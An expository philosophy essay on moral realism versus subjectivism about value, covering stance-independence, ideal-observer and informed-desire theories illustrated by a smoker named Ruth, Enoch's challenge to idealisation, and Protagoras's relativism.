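# Moral realism and subjectivism about value: the main arguments and the idea of a mind-independent standard

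## What it means for value to depend on minds

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks whether claims about good and bad, right and wrong, can be true, and what makes them true if they can. One of its oldest disputes is about whether value depends on the people who value things. Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Subjectivists agree that there are truths about good and bad, but think that attitudes make them true. An attitude here is any state of favouring or disfavouring something, such as desire, approval or disgust. Plato gave the dispute an early form in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

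The dispute covers all evaluative facts, not only moral ones. An evaluative fact is any fact about what is good, bad, right, wrong or worth caring about. If pain is bad for the person who feels it, that is an evaluative fact, just as the wrongness of theft is. Philosophers mostly argue about moral cases, but much of what they say applies to the others.

### One claim, four readings

Realists and subjectivists can both believe that stealing is wrong, but they disagree about why. Realists think it is a fact, and that nobody's disapproval of theft makes it true. Subjectivists think disapproval does make it true, but they differ about whose disapproval counts and under what conditions. In the crudest version, simple subjectivism, speakers who call stealing wrong are reporting their own disapproval, much as a patient reports a headache. More careful subjectivists appeal to idealised attitudes,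 which are the attitudes a person would have under improved conditions such as full information and consistency.

Expressivists deny that evaluative sentences describe anything, even the speaker's feelings. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer suggested in 1936 that calling the theft of money wrong is just like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. This differs from simple subjectivism, which holds that such sentences report the speaker's feelings. Someone who says "I am disgusted" at a bad smell makes an assertion and may be lying, whereas someone who groans expresses disgust without asserting anything that could be false. Later expressivists called quasi-realists accept this starting point and try to show that they can still legitimately talk of evaluative truth and fact.

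J. L. Mackie, who coined the name "error theory" in 1977, agreed with realists that moral claims aim to state facts about objective values, but thought that the world contains no such values. Atheists similarly think that "God loves you" aims to state a fact but is false because there is no God. An error theorist will accept the sentence "Stealing is not wrong" because nothing has the property of being wrong, just as anyone accepts "My dog is not a unicorn" because there are no unicorns. But error theorists do not conclude that stealing is permissible, because they think nothing has the property of being permissible either.

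Richard Joyce makes much the same distinctions, with these examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Anti-Realism*. He uses "non-objectivism" for the broad view that moral facts exist but depend on minds, because many philosophers reserve "subjectivism" for the crude reporting version. He says no professional philosopher accepts that version.

Unlike the other two camps, realists and subjectivists both hold that evaluative claims are meant to state truths and that some of them do. They disagree about what makes those claims true. Joyce illustrates the difference with a diamond. It is made of carbon, and would be even if everyone thought otherwise. It may also be worth $1,000, but it would be worth less if everyone came to think so. Subjectivists think that value in general is more like the price than the carbon. This does not make them sceptics, since a jeweller can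 know what a diamond is worth. If anything, scepticism is a greater threat to realists, because everyone could be mistaken about facts that do not depend on what people think.

### Objective, absolute, natural

In popular discussion, "subjective" and "relative" are nearly synonyms, and "objective" tends to suggest either science or God. Joyce separates three distinctions. The first, between objective and subjective, concerns what makes a moral fact a fact. The second, between absolute and relative, concerns its scope. Relativists think a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group, and absolutists deny this. The third is between natural and non-natural moral facts, where a natural fact is one that fits within the world science describes.

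A view can be relativist without being subjectivist. A believer in caste might hold that no act is simply required or forbidden, but only required or forbidden relative to a caste, and that the universe would be like this even if everyone found the arrangement repugnant. The example works only if the relativity is fundamental. If the believer claimed only that priests must fast and labourers need not, an absolutist could agree, just as everyone accepts that surgeons have duties their patients lack. Dasgupta (2025) gives a more everyday example in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*. The salt is to the right of the pepper for one diner and to the left for the diner opposite. Which is to the right is relative to a point of view, but that point of view is just the position of a chair and doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

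A theory can make moral status depend on a response and still be absolutist, with one standard for everybody. Roderick Firth, for example, proposed in 1952 that the moral status of an act lies in how an ideal observer, someone omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate, would respond to it. Other subjectivists accept relativism. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, cites R. B. Brandt's suggestion that right and wrong, for each person, depend on the moral code that person would prefer for society if fully informed and rational. Two such people might prefer different codes, so the same act could be right for one and wrong for the other.

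Whether value depends on minds is a separate question from whether it is part of nature. A person who identifies goodness with whatever people approve of has a theory that is naturalistic but not objective, since approval is an ordinary psychological phenomenon. A utilitarian who identifies obligation with producing happiness can be both a naturalist and a realist, though many realists are neither utilitarians nor naturalists. A less familiar view, that God's approval makes acts right, places the source of value in a mind but outside nature.

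### Why "mind-independent" is too blunt

Realists often say that value is mind-independent, but taken literally, this would exclude many of them. "Pain is bad, whatever anyone thinks of it" is clearly a realist claim, yet pain is a mental state and could not exist without minds. Intentions matter too, which is why a shove differs morally from a stumble. Joyce surveys theories on which some moral claims are true and finds hardly any serious one that leaves out mental activity altogether. Kant's theory, for example, gives unconditional worth to a good will, and Richard Boyd's ties goodness to the satisfaction of human needs.

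A looser requirement has the opposite problem, because it fails to separate realism from subjectivism. Some realists have asked only that moral truths hold independently of our evidence for them. As Milo points out, a crude subjectivist can meet that condition. If "good for Tom" just means "desired by Tom", then there is a definite fact about whether something is good for Tom, and the evidence may mislead everyone about it.

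Milo's solution is to distinguish two kinds of mind-dependence. A moral fact is weakly mind-dependent if it is partly made up of mental states. It is strongly mind-dependent if other facts give rise to it only because someone has, or would have under ideal conditions, some attitude or belief about those facts. Milo calls facts "stance-independent" if they are not strongly mind-dependent. A stance is a belief, desire, approval or similar state directed at something.

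Hedonistic utilitarianism illustrates the difference between weak and strong mind-dependence. Two people could agree that an act is wrong exactly when it fails to maximise pleasure and the absence of pain, and so condemn the same acts, but disagree about why those acts are wrong. One says that failing to maximise pleasure and the absence of pain is simply what wrongness consists in. The other says that the acts are wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of them, and that without this disapproval there would be pain but no wrongness. Both make wrongness weakly mind-dependent, since on both views it depends on pleasure and pain, but only the second makes it strongly mind-dependent. Hedonism as a list of what is good and bad is therefore neutral between realism and subjectivism, and a hedonist takes a side by explaining why the things on the list are good or bad.

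Realists have since made the requirement explicit for hypothetical attitudes as well as actual ones. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, calls a fact stance-independent, roughly, if one can give a full metaphysical account of it without mentioning any attitudinal state or activity, actual or counterfactual. Shafer-Landau (2005), in *Moral Realism*, likewise denies that moral principles are made true by ratification from an ideal standpoint or by any actual or hypothetical consensus. Without the clause about ideal standpoints, a subjectivist could appeal to idealised rather than actual attitudes and still claim to be a realist.

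Whether a morality that God determines counts as mind-independent depends on how the definition is worded. *If God Is the Source of Morality, Would that Mean Morality Is Subjective?*, published by the Christian site Moral Apologetics, quotes Shafer-Landau on judgements that are true independently of what any *human being* thinks of them. The site welcomes this wording because a morality that God determines would then be objective. Milo's definition does not restrict whose stance it is, so it makes a morality that rests on God's approval stance-dependent. His definition is better for the present purpose because Socrates asked his question about gods, and it would be odd to settle it by ruling that their attitudes do not count.

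### Varying with attitudes and holding because of them

"Depends" needs as much care as "mind". Joyce illustrates some of its possible meanings with an imaginary judge called Mary. A thing might be good if and only if Mary approves of it, if and only if she would approve of it in certain circumstances, or if and only if it merits her approval. A realist could accept the last of these, since a thing might merit approval because of what it is like rather than because of Mary's reaction.

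Two things can be true of exactly the same cases without it being clear which explains the other. Suppose that the gods are infallible and love all pious acts and no others. Socrates' question would still be open: are the acts pious because the gods love them, or do the gods love them because they are pious? For the same reason, "value would change if attitudes changed" is not equivalent to "things have value because of attitudes". A host who thinks it right to please guests should serve fish to one and lentils to another if their tastes differ, but may consistently think that the duty to please guests does not depend on anyone's taste. Value could also depend on minds without varying between them. Dasgupta mentions Christine Korsgaard's view that normative judgements are true in virtue of what it is to be a free agent who acts for reasons. If she is right, those truths have their source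 in agents, even though no two agents could differ in the relevant respect.

In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) treats an evaluative fact as dependent on an attitude if the fact holds at least partly because of that attitude. He examines the definitions of Sharon Street, who counts as realists only those who believe in normative facts that hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. He finds that, surprisingly, these definitions make preference utilitarians anti-realists. Preference utilitarians think that a person ought to do an act if, and because, it serves everyone's preferences better than the alternatives, and preferences are attitudes. They count as anti-realists even if they insist that their principle is true whatever anybody thinks of it. So do ethical egoists who equate a person's good with getting what that person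 desires.

One response is to ask whether the fact that preferences matter itself holds because of attitudes. Berker thinks that Street in effect takes this approach, and he raises two objections to it. First, the anti-realist must explain every such fact by attitudes, then explain by attitudes the fact that those attitudes explain it, and so on without end. Second, and worse, David Lewis and Bernard Williams no longer count as anti-realists, and a definition that leaves Lewis off the subjectivist side must be wrong somewhere. Lewis can be read as explaining value by people's attitudes, and Williams as explaining reasons for action that way, but neither thought that attitudes also made the explanation true.

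We can sort these cases without the regress by asking whether anything has value that does not come from somebody's favouring it. A preference utilitarian with realist leanings thinks that satisfying preferences does, and that it would be good even in a society of ascetics who all disapproved of it. A subjectivist in Lewis's manner thinks that nothing has such value, and would withdraw the claim that satisfying preferences is good if it turned out that nobody, even on reflection, was disposed to value it.

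### Three cases

Elizabeth Tropman's 2018 criterion, which Joyce reports, is more exact than most. By this criterion, the fact that an act is wrong is objective if and only if it does not depend solely on some actual or hypothetical agent's belief or attitude about the act's being wrong, or on such an agent's favour or disfavour towards the act.

Classic hedonistic utilitarianism counts as a realist theory. Joyce's explanation is that people's happiness does not settle an act's status by itself, since it also matters how much happiness the alternatives would have produced. A better reason is that the pain an act causes is not an attitude towards the act, and the victim might suffer without knowing that anyone had acted. Some philosophers, including Street according to Berker, think that pain is partly made up of attitudes, so that a sensation hurts only if the person who has it dislikes it.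 On that theory, the badness of the bare sensation does depend on an attitude towards it. But a hedonist can still be a realist by answering that the bad thing is the sensation and the dislike together, and that this combination is bad even if nobody has a further attitude towards it.

The price of a diamond should count as mind-dependent, and by Milo's definition it does, because there would be no price without people who want diamonds and will give something up for them. Tropman wrote her criterion for moral predicates, and applying it to prices shows a weakness in the word "only". The number of diamonds on the market also helps to set the price, so on a strict reading the criterion makes the price objective. Berker's phrase "even in part" errs in the other direction, as the case of the preference utilitarian shows. The dispute is mainly about whether a thing would have any value if nobody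 favoured it, rather than whether favouring is the sole cause of its value or one cause among several. By that test, the price is clearly mind-dependent.

An ideal-observer theory is the most instructive of the three because different tests classify it differently. If every human being came to admire theft, Firth's observer, who is by definition dispassionate and fully informed, need not change its verdict. The theory therefore looks realist by a test of whether value varies with people's *actual* attitudes. Firth himself called it objectivist because an act can be wrong even if no ideal observer exists, as long as one would respond to it in the relevant way. But the act is still wrong because of that hypothetical response, so Milo, Tropman and Cuneo would class the theory as mind-dependent. Firth's label is compatible with theirs, since he was denying that wrongness depends on the existence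 of a mind, while they are asking whether it depends on a verdict.

### Is there anything to define?

Gideon Rosen doubted that more precise definitions would help. In *Objectivity and Modern Idealism* (1994), which Joyce quotes, Rosen grants that people have some sense of when talk of objectivity is appropriate. There are also good metaphors for the difference between objective matters and others. Michael Dummett likened inquiry into the former to astronomy or exploration, and inquiry into the latter to sculpture or imaginative writing. But every attempt Rosen knew of to find the principle behind the metaphors had failed, and he concluded that "there is ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss".

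Part of Rosen's case, as Dasgupta presents it, is that the contrast between the world in itself and what we bring to it belongs with an old picture of the self as something outside nature. Once we regard ourselves as embodied creatures among others, the contrast no longer matters. Dasgupta finds this argument forceful and adds a puzzle. Someone looking at a square figure has the odd property of being such that the figure is square. If that property counts as part of the viewer, the figure's shape depends on the viewer. This seems absurd, but unless the ordinary boundary between self and surroundings is privileged in the world itself, what counts as "independent of us" depends only on where we happen to draw the line. Dasgupta thinks that a naturalist may believe in such a privileged boundary, and that Rosen therefore goes too far. But he also argues that full objectivity involves a normativity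 that cannot be reduced to any natural fact. He does not believe in that sort of normativity, so he does not believe in objectivity either.

Rosen's doubt weakens the argument about value less than it seems to. Asking whether pain is bad because people are against it requires the everyday distinction between an attitude and its object, and an everyday grasp of "because". Subjectivists rely on both as much as realists do. If the distinction did collapse, so would the claim that attitudes make things good, and subjectivism would gain nothing. Rosen's doubt is a stronger objection to the hope of a single notion of objectivity that would serve for ethics, mathematics, colour and physics.

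### What "realism" will mean

The two main reference articles on the subject differ on whether the definition of moral realism should include mind-independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, substantially revised July 2026), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defines realists as those who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Only some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought and practice. In the same encyclopedia, Joyce calls the view without this addition "minimal" realism, a term he takes from Rosen, and reserves "moral realism" for the robust kind, which includes objectivity. A subjectivist therefore counts as a realist under Sayre-McCord's definition and an anti-realist under Joyce's.

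Sayre-McCord has two reasons for leaving independence out of the definition of realism. He thinks that a test of mind-independence risks making realism about psychology impossible, and he objects that it would immediately disqualify every view on which moral facts depend on human responses. The first reason is a stronger objection to requiring mind-independence than to requiring stance-independence. Mary's sadness is a fact about a mind, but nobody's attitude towards her sadness makes her sad. Wanting an apple does require Mary to take a stance towards the apple, so Milo's definition makes the fact that she wants it stance-dependent, but this is harmless if the definition is applied only to evaluative facts. The second reason concerns classification. Milo counts John McDowell's view as a modest form of moral realism, although he reads it as making moral facts depend on our responses. A definition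 that includes stance-independence would exclude any such view from realism.

Other philosophers tend to use "realism" as Joyce does. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, observes that most philosophers would unhesitatingly call a view irrealist if it held that an act is wrong for a person if and only if that person disapproves of doing it. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, in *The Moral Universe*, reject definitions that include only what all self-described realists share. They take realism to be centrally the view that there is a moral reality "not of our own creation" whose standards deserve our allegiance, which requires those standards to have authority as well as independence. *Defining Moral Realism* (2022), by Foster and Schroeder, treats the meaning of the term as one of the things in dispute, which seems right.

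The word "objective" can't distinguish realism from subjectivism either, because many philosophers on the subjectivist side also use it for their own views. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) defends a kind of objectivity that comes from our attitudes and consists in holding from every standpoint. Milo is willing to call a moral truth objective if it rests on an impartial stance.

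From here on, "realism" means the view that some evaluative claims are true and stance-independent, meaning that their truth does not depend on what any actual or idealised person thinks or feels about the matter. "Subjectivism" means the view that some evaluative claims are true and that actual or idealised attitudes make them so. "Mind-independent" means only stance-independent. On this usage, a hedonist may be a realist, and Firth is a subjectivist despite his objectivism.

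## How subjectivist theories derive value from attitudes

Subjectivists think that attitudes make things good, but people's attitudes often conflict or rest on mistakes. Most subjectivist theories therefore start with somebody's attitudes, correct them, and count as good whatever the corrected attitudes favour. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives a common form, on which a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The word "because" makes this a subjectivist claim, since a realist could accept the claim without it.

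One case shows how the main theories differ. Ruth, a smoker, wants a cigarette, but she wishes she didn't want it because she hates being at the mercy of a craving. She also thinks smoking is about as risky as breathing city air, when it is far riskier. Would smoking the cigarette be good?

### Starting from the smoker's own attitudes

Simple subjectivists derive value from the attitudes people actually have, without correcting them. On their view, when Ruth says that smoking the cigarette is good, she is reporting that she approves of smoking it. She wants the cigarette but is unhappy about wanting it, so a simple subjectivist must first decide which of these attitudes counts as approval. Her mistake about the danger makes no difference either way. If approving is just wanting, her statement is true, and a doctor who explains the risk cannot show that it was false. The doctor can only change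 Ruth's attitude, so that the same statement would be false if she repeated it. A friend who calls the cigarette bad does not contradict her either, because the friend is reporting his own disapproval.

David Lewis's theory deals better with Ruth's conflict. He presented it in a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, and elsewhere described his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". In the summary to a reprint of his contribution, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He notes that this leaves five things to specify: what valuing is, which category is appropriate, what conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or only contingently.

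For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines fully and accurately what the thing would be like. "We" refers to everyone who shares the relevant dispositions, which may be only the speaker. Lewis construed every desire as a desire to have some property oneself. Even people who want there to be more pleasure in the world want to inhabit a world with more pleasure in it. The things that can be values are therefore presumably properties that a person could want to have, such as being free of a craving.

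Lewis offers the equivalence as an analytic definition, one that is true because of what the word "value" means. He denies it implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort". Some subjectivists try to avoid this problem by fixing the standard to the attitudes people actually have.

Ruth desires the cigarette but does not desire to desire it, so in Lewis's sense she does not value smoking. If she would feel the same way after vividly imagining life with and without cigarettes, smoking is not a value for her. But her mistake is about how likely emphysema is, and imagining the disease in detail would teach her only how bad it is. A follower of Lewis can reply that the definition is meant to identify ends. If Ruth, once properly acquainted with illness and health, would want to want health, then health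 is a value, and how much cigarettes threaten it is a medical question.

Lewis based value on second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, partly because he wanted value to be conceptually connected to motivation. People whose desires are as they want them to be will pursue what they value. Ruth wants to smoke but wishes she didn't, so she may well smoke. Nolan finds a gap in this account. Lewis seems to have thought that stealing can be wrong even when it would do the most good for people in dire need, but a desire to desire what is good does not explain why anyone would refrain from stealing in such a case.

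Peter Railton's corrections to people's desires go further. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk will make him feel worse while clear liquids would help. Lonnie-Plus is a version of Lonnie with full information about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) gives the general condition that X is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person wants the actual person to desire X.

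Ruth's counterpart, Ruth-Plus, is an adviser rather than a model to copy, because the two have different needs. For example, Ruth badly needs a leaflet about lung disease that would be no use to Ruth-Plus. Ruth-Plus knows the real odds, how Ruth's body would react to stopping, and how her earlier attempts to quit went. She would presumably want Ruth to lose the desire to smoke, but she might still want Ruth to have this one cigarette if Ruth were on her way to a funeral and more likely to succeed in quitting next week.

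*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) lists Railton among the subjectivists, even though he jokes that his position might be called "stark, raving moral realism" and Ruth-Plus's advice depends on ordinary facts, such as the state of Ruth's lungs. Subjectivists think that informed desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it.

Sharon Street's constructivism starts from everything Ruth values, without predicting how she would feel after learning about lung disease. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), Street says that a judgement that something is a reason for a person is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. This scrutiny also takes account of the facts, so it corrects Ruth's view of the risk. Its standards come from what it is to value anything at all. For example, someone who knows she has to stop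 smoking to stay healthy but sees no reason at all to stop does not really care about her health, even if she claims to.

Suppose Ruth thinks the pleasure of smoking counts for something but that living to see her grandchildren grow up counts for much more. On Street's view, it follows from her own values and the true risk that she should not smoke. This holds even if a vivid account of the dangers would make her so anxious that she smoked more and stopped minding. For Lewis and Railton, such a reaction could in principle change the conclusion. The limitation of Street's procedure is that nothing outside Ruth's standpoint can correct her values. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent person with terrible aims would be making no mistake.

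### Replacing the smoker

Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can imagine them vividly. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. This observer considers Ruth's craving and her wish to be rid of it as facts among others, but does not have to follow either.

Firth designed his theory for moral judgements, so it answers a different question from Railton's. On Firth's theory, it is wrong for Ruth to smoke if and only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If only some would disapprove, it is false that the act is wrong. An ideal observer may have no reaction if Ruth smokes alone on a hillside, even though smoking is bad for her. The observer may well disapprove if she smokes beside a sleeping child, and it makes no difference whether the child is hers.

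In his contribution to the 1989 symposium, Michael Smith puts every rational agent in the place of Firth's observer. He notes that people who call an act right seem to be expressing a belief, yet they also seem bound to have some motive to do the act, at least if they are rational. This is puzzling because motives involve desires, and no belief seems to guarantee a desire. Smith's solution is that the belief is itself about desires. An act's rightness consists in the fact that the agent would desire to do it if she deliberated in accordance with the principles of reason. People who believe this of an act but are not moved at all are failing by a standard they themselves accept.

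The result then depends on which principles of reason there are. One is that people should take the means to their ends. Another candidate is what Smith calls the principle of limited altruism: if you can do something to relieve someone's pain, doing it is to that extent desirable. If Ruth has the end of being healthy, the means-end principle is enough to imply that she should stop smoking. But for it to be right for her to stop whatever her ends are, there must also be a principle that would lead any rational creature in her position to want to avoid illness. Smith's argument is about how people conceive of morality, and he allows that there may be no such principles. In that case, all judgements that acts are right are, strictly speaking, false. We could then adopt an error theory, or conclude that rightness is not everything we took it to be and settle for a relativist version of the theory.

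### Authority or agreement

Ruth could accept that Firth's observer would disapprove of her smoking beside the child and still ask why she should care, since the observer shares none of her attachments and has no stake in her life. Railton describes someone who takes this attitude to justice, borrowing Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him. Knave knows what justice is and admits that his attitude is unjust, but adds, "But what is that to me?" Railton concludes that moral standards can be genuine even if some rational people have no reason to comply with them. That position is consistent, but it gives up one of the main attractions of subjectivism, which was supposed to explain why value matters to the people it applies to. A stranger's attitudes matter no more to Knave than a realist's independent standard would.

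Ruth has more reason to listen to Ruth-Plus, whose advice comes from Ruth's own character and concerns. But different people's advisers might disagree. A second smoker, Victor, might know the odds, have imagined the illnesses in detail, and still want to be a man who smokes. His improved self would be content for him to continue, while Ruth's wants her to stop. This disagreement is harmless when it concerns cigarettes, but advisers could also disagree about honesty or kindness. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this failure to converge as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Lewis's elastic "we" accommodates the problem but doesn't solve it, because it settles how many people Ruth is speaking for without making the others agree with her.

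Smith argues that morality requires agreement. Philippa Foot had pointed out that the people of besieged Leningrad were not troubled by the thought that their defence against the Germans depended entirely on a contingent devotion to their city. She saw no reason why moral people should not be devoted to justice in the same way. Smith replies that a Leningrader who loves Leningrad can see that she would have loved Berlin if she had grown up there, so it would be absurd for her to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If we cared about justice only in that way, it would be equally absurd to disapprove of someone who cares only for himself. We could dislike him, as we might dislike a person who grins all the time, but we could not think he was making a mistake.

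This shows that disapproval involves holding people to a standard they may be failing to meet. It is less clear that every rational creature would have to accept that standard. Simon Blackburn, whom Smith quotes, thinks nasty people may be selfish or malignant without reasoning badly, and calls the hope of proving them unreasonable the "holy grail" of moral philosophy. Smith answers that malignance is a kind of insensitivity to reasons. Lewis thought that treating malignance as a failure of rationality was only playing with words.

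If Smith is right about the principles of reason, his theory escapes both difficulties. Ruth would have the same judge as everyone else, and the judge would be Ruth herself, thinking clearly. But it is then doubtful that attitudes make acts right. Smith's principles let us derive evaluative truths from facts about our circumstances. If it is simply a valid principle that another person's pain is a reason to relieve it, a realist can say that rational agents want to relieve pain because they recognise that reason. Their agreement would be a sign of the evaluative fact, not its source. To remain a subjectivist, Smith would need to explain why the principles are valid without relying on evaluative truths that hold independently of attitudes.

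Noggle (1996), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, objects that ideal observers, even as improved versions of oneself, seem to sever the connection between people and their well-being that made desire theories attractive. He responds by distinguishing the central concerns that make up a person's identity from more peripheral ones. If Ruth's wish to be free of the habit is central and her craving is peripheral, her present concerns already count against the cigarette, and she need not consult an improved self. Carlsmith adds that hypothetical selves have no more authority over what people should value than the world does, unless people choose to grant them that authority.

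Sobel thinks this worry is exaggerated. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, is hardly alienated from the good of eating it. It would also be odd for a visitor to refuse to ask local people about restaurants for fear that their answers would give her alien desires. These examples are convincing because the new information engages tastes the person already has. They are less reassuring about Ruth-Plus, whose imagination is unlimited and who might have come to care about things that nothing in the actual Ruth responds to.

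### Why correct the attitudes at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), the target of Sobel's paper, raises a more basic doubt about whether subjectivists can justify correcting attitudes at all. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check their watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the watch could never be wrong and there would be no point in checking the battery. In the same way, it makes sense to correct Ruth's attitudes for ignorance if they are evidence of whether the cigarette is good. But subjectivists think that attitudes make things good, so Enoch asks what error there could be to remove.

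Subjectivists get the wrong results if they derive value from people's actual attitudes. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Enoch therefore thinks that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual attitudes, but doing so leads to hopeless conclusions about what is valuable. Relying on idealised attitudes leads to better conclusions, but only realists have good reasons for doing so.

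Enoch argues that getting the right answers is not enough to justify idealisation, since many different theories could do so. Lewis had also appealed to the ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when unsure whether it would be good for oneself. Enoch answers that people do this because they are at least implicitly realists, trying to find out about values that already exist. He concedes that his argument does not affect subjectivists who mean to revise the ordinary notion of value rather than describe it. As Sobel observes, this is a large concession, because prominent subjectivists, including Lewis and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

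Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what the options would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour somebody likes best. The organisers might vary the order of the flavours, have the taster cleanse her palate, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or believing that one of them *ought* to. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and her response then settles which is her favourite.

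Ruth wants a cigarette that she pictures as almost harmless, but no such cigarette is available. In Sobel's terms, her desire is not for the option as it is. Anyone who starts from the idea that getting what she wants is good for Ruth therefore already has a reason to ask whether she wants the real cigarette. A lack of interest can be misleading for the same reason. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and does not want it is indifferent to pineapple as she imagines it.

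Sobel also rejects Enoch's assumption that subjectivists should start with actual attitudes unless they have a special reason not to. Enoch based this assumption on the aims of earlier theories. Bernard Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what that person does, and Railton wanted a person's good to suit the person as he or she actually is. But Williams also wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to be moved by their reasons, so he cannot have meant that only actual motives count. Railton required that a person's good not be intolerably alienating, and something the person would love on trying it meets that requirement.

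Some of the corrections need no hypothetical attitudes. Donald Hubin counts only people's actual intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) and uses the facts to work out what would satisfy them. If Ruth wants a long life for its own sake, the true risk of smoking counts against the cigarette. Enoch objects that Hubin also owes an explanation of why some desires count and others do not. In Ruth's case the explanation seems easy, since anyone who wants a thing only as a means has no reason of their own to keep wanting it after learning that it defeats the end. The pineapple case is harder for Hubin, who has to find an existing intrinsic desire that eating pineapple would satisfy.

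Enoch returned to the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, observing that philosophers who explain value by our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Dorsey, by contrast, argues that idealisation is central to subjectivism, though he thinks both its critics and its defenders have misunderstood its role.

Sobel's reply justifies correcting people's ignorance about their options, but not every correction that subjectivists have proposed. Firth's observer is impartial as well as informed, and impartiality does not give anyone a more accurate picture of an option. A mother knows what her child's pain is like at least as well as a dispassionate stranger does, so subjectivists about morality need another reason to discount her partiality. They might say that to judge morally just is to judge from a standpoint that everyone can share. Enoch's watch example does not count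 against this claim, which is about what makes a judgement moral, not about removing error. But Knave can agree that moral judgements come from a shared standpoint and still ask why that should matter to him.

Sobel mentions another possible rationale, that people with all the facts are more rational and their desires therefore less arbitrary. He sets it aside because it does not fit what subjectivists have proposed. The rationale would also expose them to Hallvard Lillehammer's objection that a metaphysically modest theory should not rely on a normative notion such as rationality to justify its starting point.

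### Too many lives for one judge

If idealisation is meant to give the judge an accurate picture of the options, it must be possible for someone to have one. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all argued that nobody could have an accurate picture of every life a person might lead. In Sobel's example, a judge comparing all the first kisses she might have had would need to know what each would have been like *as a first kiss*, but after experiencing several she could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed. Rosati argued that people appreciate a life through particular traits and sensitivities, and that those that enable someone to see the point of life in a convent may prevent her from seeing the point of life as a racing driver. A judge who combined all these traits might no longer be a version of the person whose good was in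 question.

Giving the judge amnesia between lives does not help much. She could begin each life without memories of the others, but to compare them she would have to remember them all at the end, from whatever point of view she had by then.

A better response is to require less of the judge. Sobel notes that Williams required only that people not rely on false beliefs, and that Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. On this approach, each choice has its own judge, who needs to understand only the options in that choice. If Ruth learns the real risks of smoking and gets an accurate idea of the illnesses and of life without the craving, she can compare smoking with not smoking, even if she doesn't know what it would have been like to be a nun.

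This preserves the everyday verdicts but does not give a complete ranking of lives. Judges with different points of view might prefer the convent to the racetrack, the racetrack to a farm, and the farm to the convent, so that no life ranked best. For some pairs of lives, there may also be no point of view from which a person could appreciate both. A realist can still say that one of them is better for her, but subjectivists who ground a person's good in informed preferences cannot. They should say that neither life is better for her and that the two are not equally good either, because an informed judgement that they were equal would also require a point of view from which she could appreciate both.

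## What an unchanging standard of value would have to be like

The subjectivists who correct Ruth's attitudes all accept that something can seem good without being good. Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, apparently did not. He wrote that "man is the measure of all things", and in the *Theaetetus* Plato has Socrates take this to mean that things are, for each person, as they appear to that person. If the same wind chills one man and not another, it is cold for the first and not for the second, and there is no further question of how it is in itself. Speaking on Protagoras's behalf, Socrates extends the doctrine to value by saying that whatever a city considers just is just for that city, for as long as it considers it so.

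Plato's most famous reply applies Protagoras's doctrine to itself. Most people think Protagoras is wrong, so if whatever seems true is true, he is wrong. A follower can answer that he is wrong only *for them*, a qualification that Socrates tends to drop. This avoids the contradiction, but Protagoras can then tell his critics only that his doctrine is true for him, which is awkward because he charged fees for teaching.

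Plato's argument about predictions is better. If a patient expects no fever tomorrow and his doctor expects one, one of them will turn out to be wrong. Similarly, cities pass laws for their future benefit, and thinking that a law will be beneficial does not make it so. But this proves less than a realist needs. Plato adds that a cook can predict better than a guest how much the guest will enjoy dinner, and in that case the guest's enjoyment still settles who was right. Lewis and Railton could therefore accept the whole argument.

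In the *Protagoras*, Socrates describes an art of measurement that would correct our judgments of pleasure and pain. Pleasures and pains seem greater when they are near, just as objects look larger close up. People who go by these appearances keep changing their minds and regretting their choices. The art of measurement would stop appearances from misleading them by showing how large each pleasure or pain really is. Socrates assumes for the sake of argument that pleasure is the good and, separately, that it comes in amounts.

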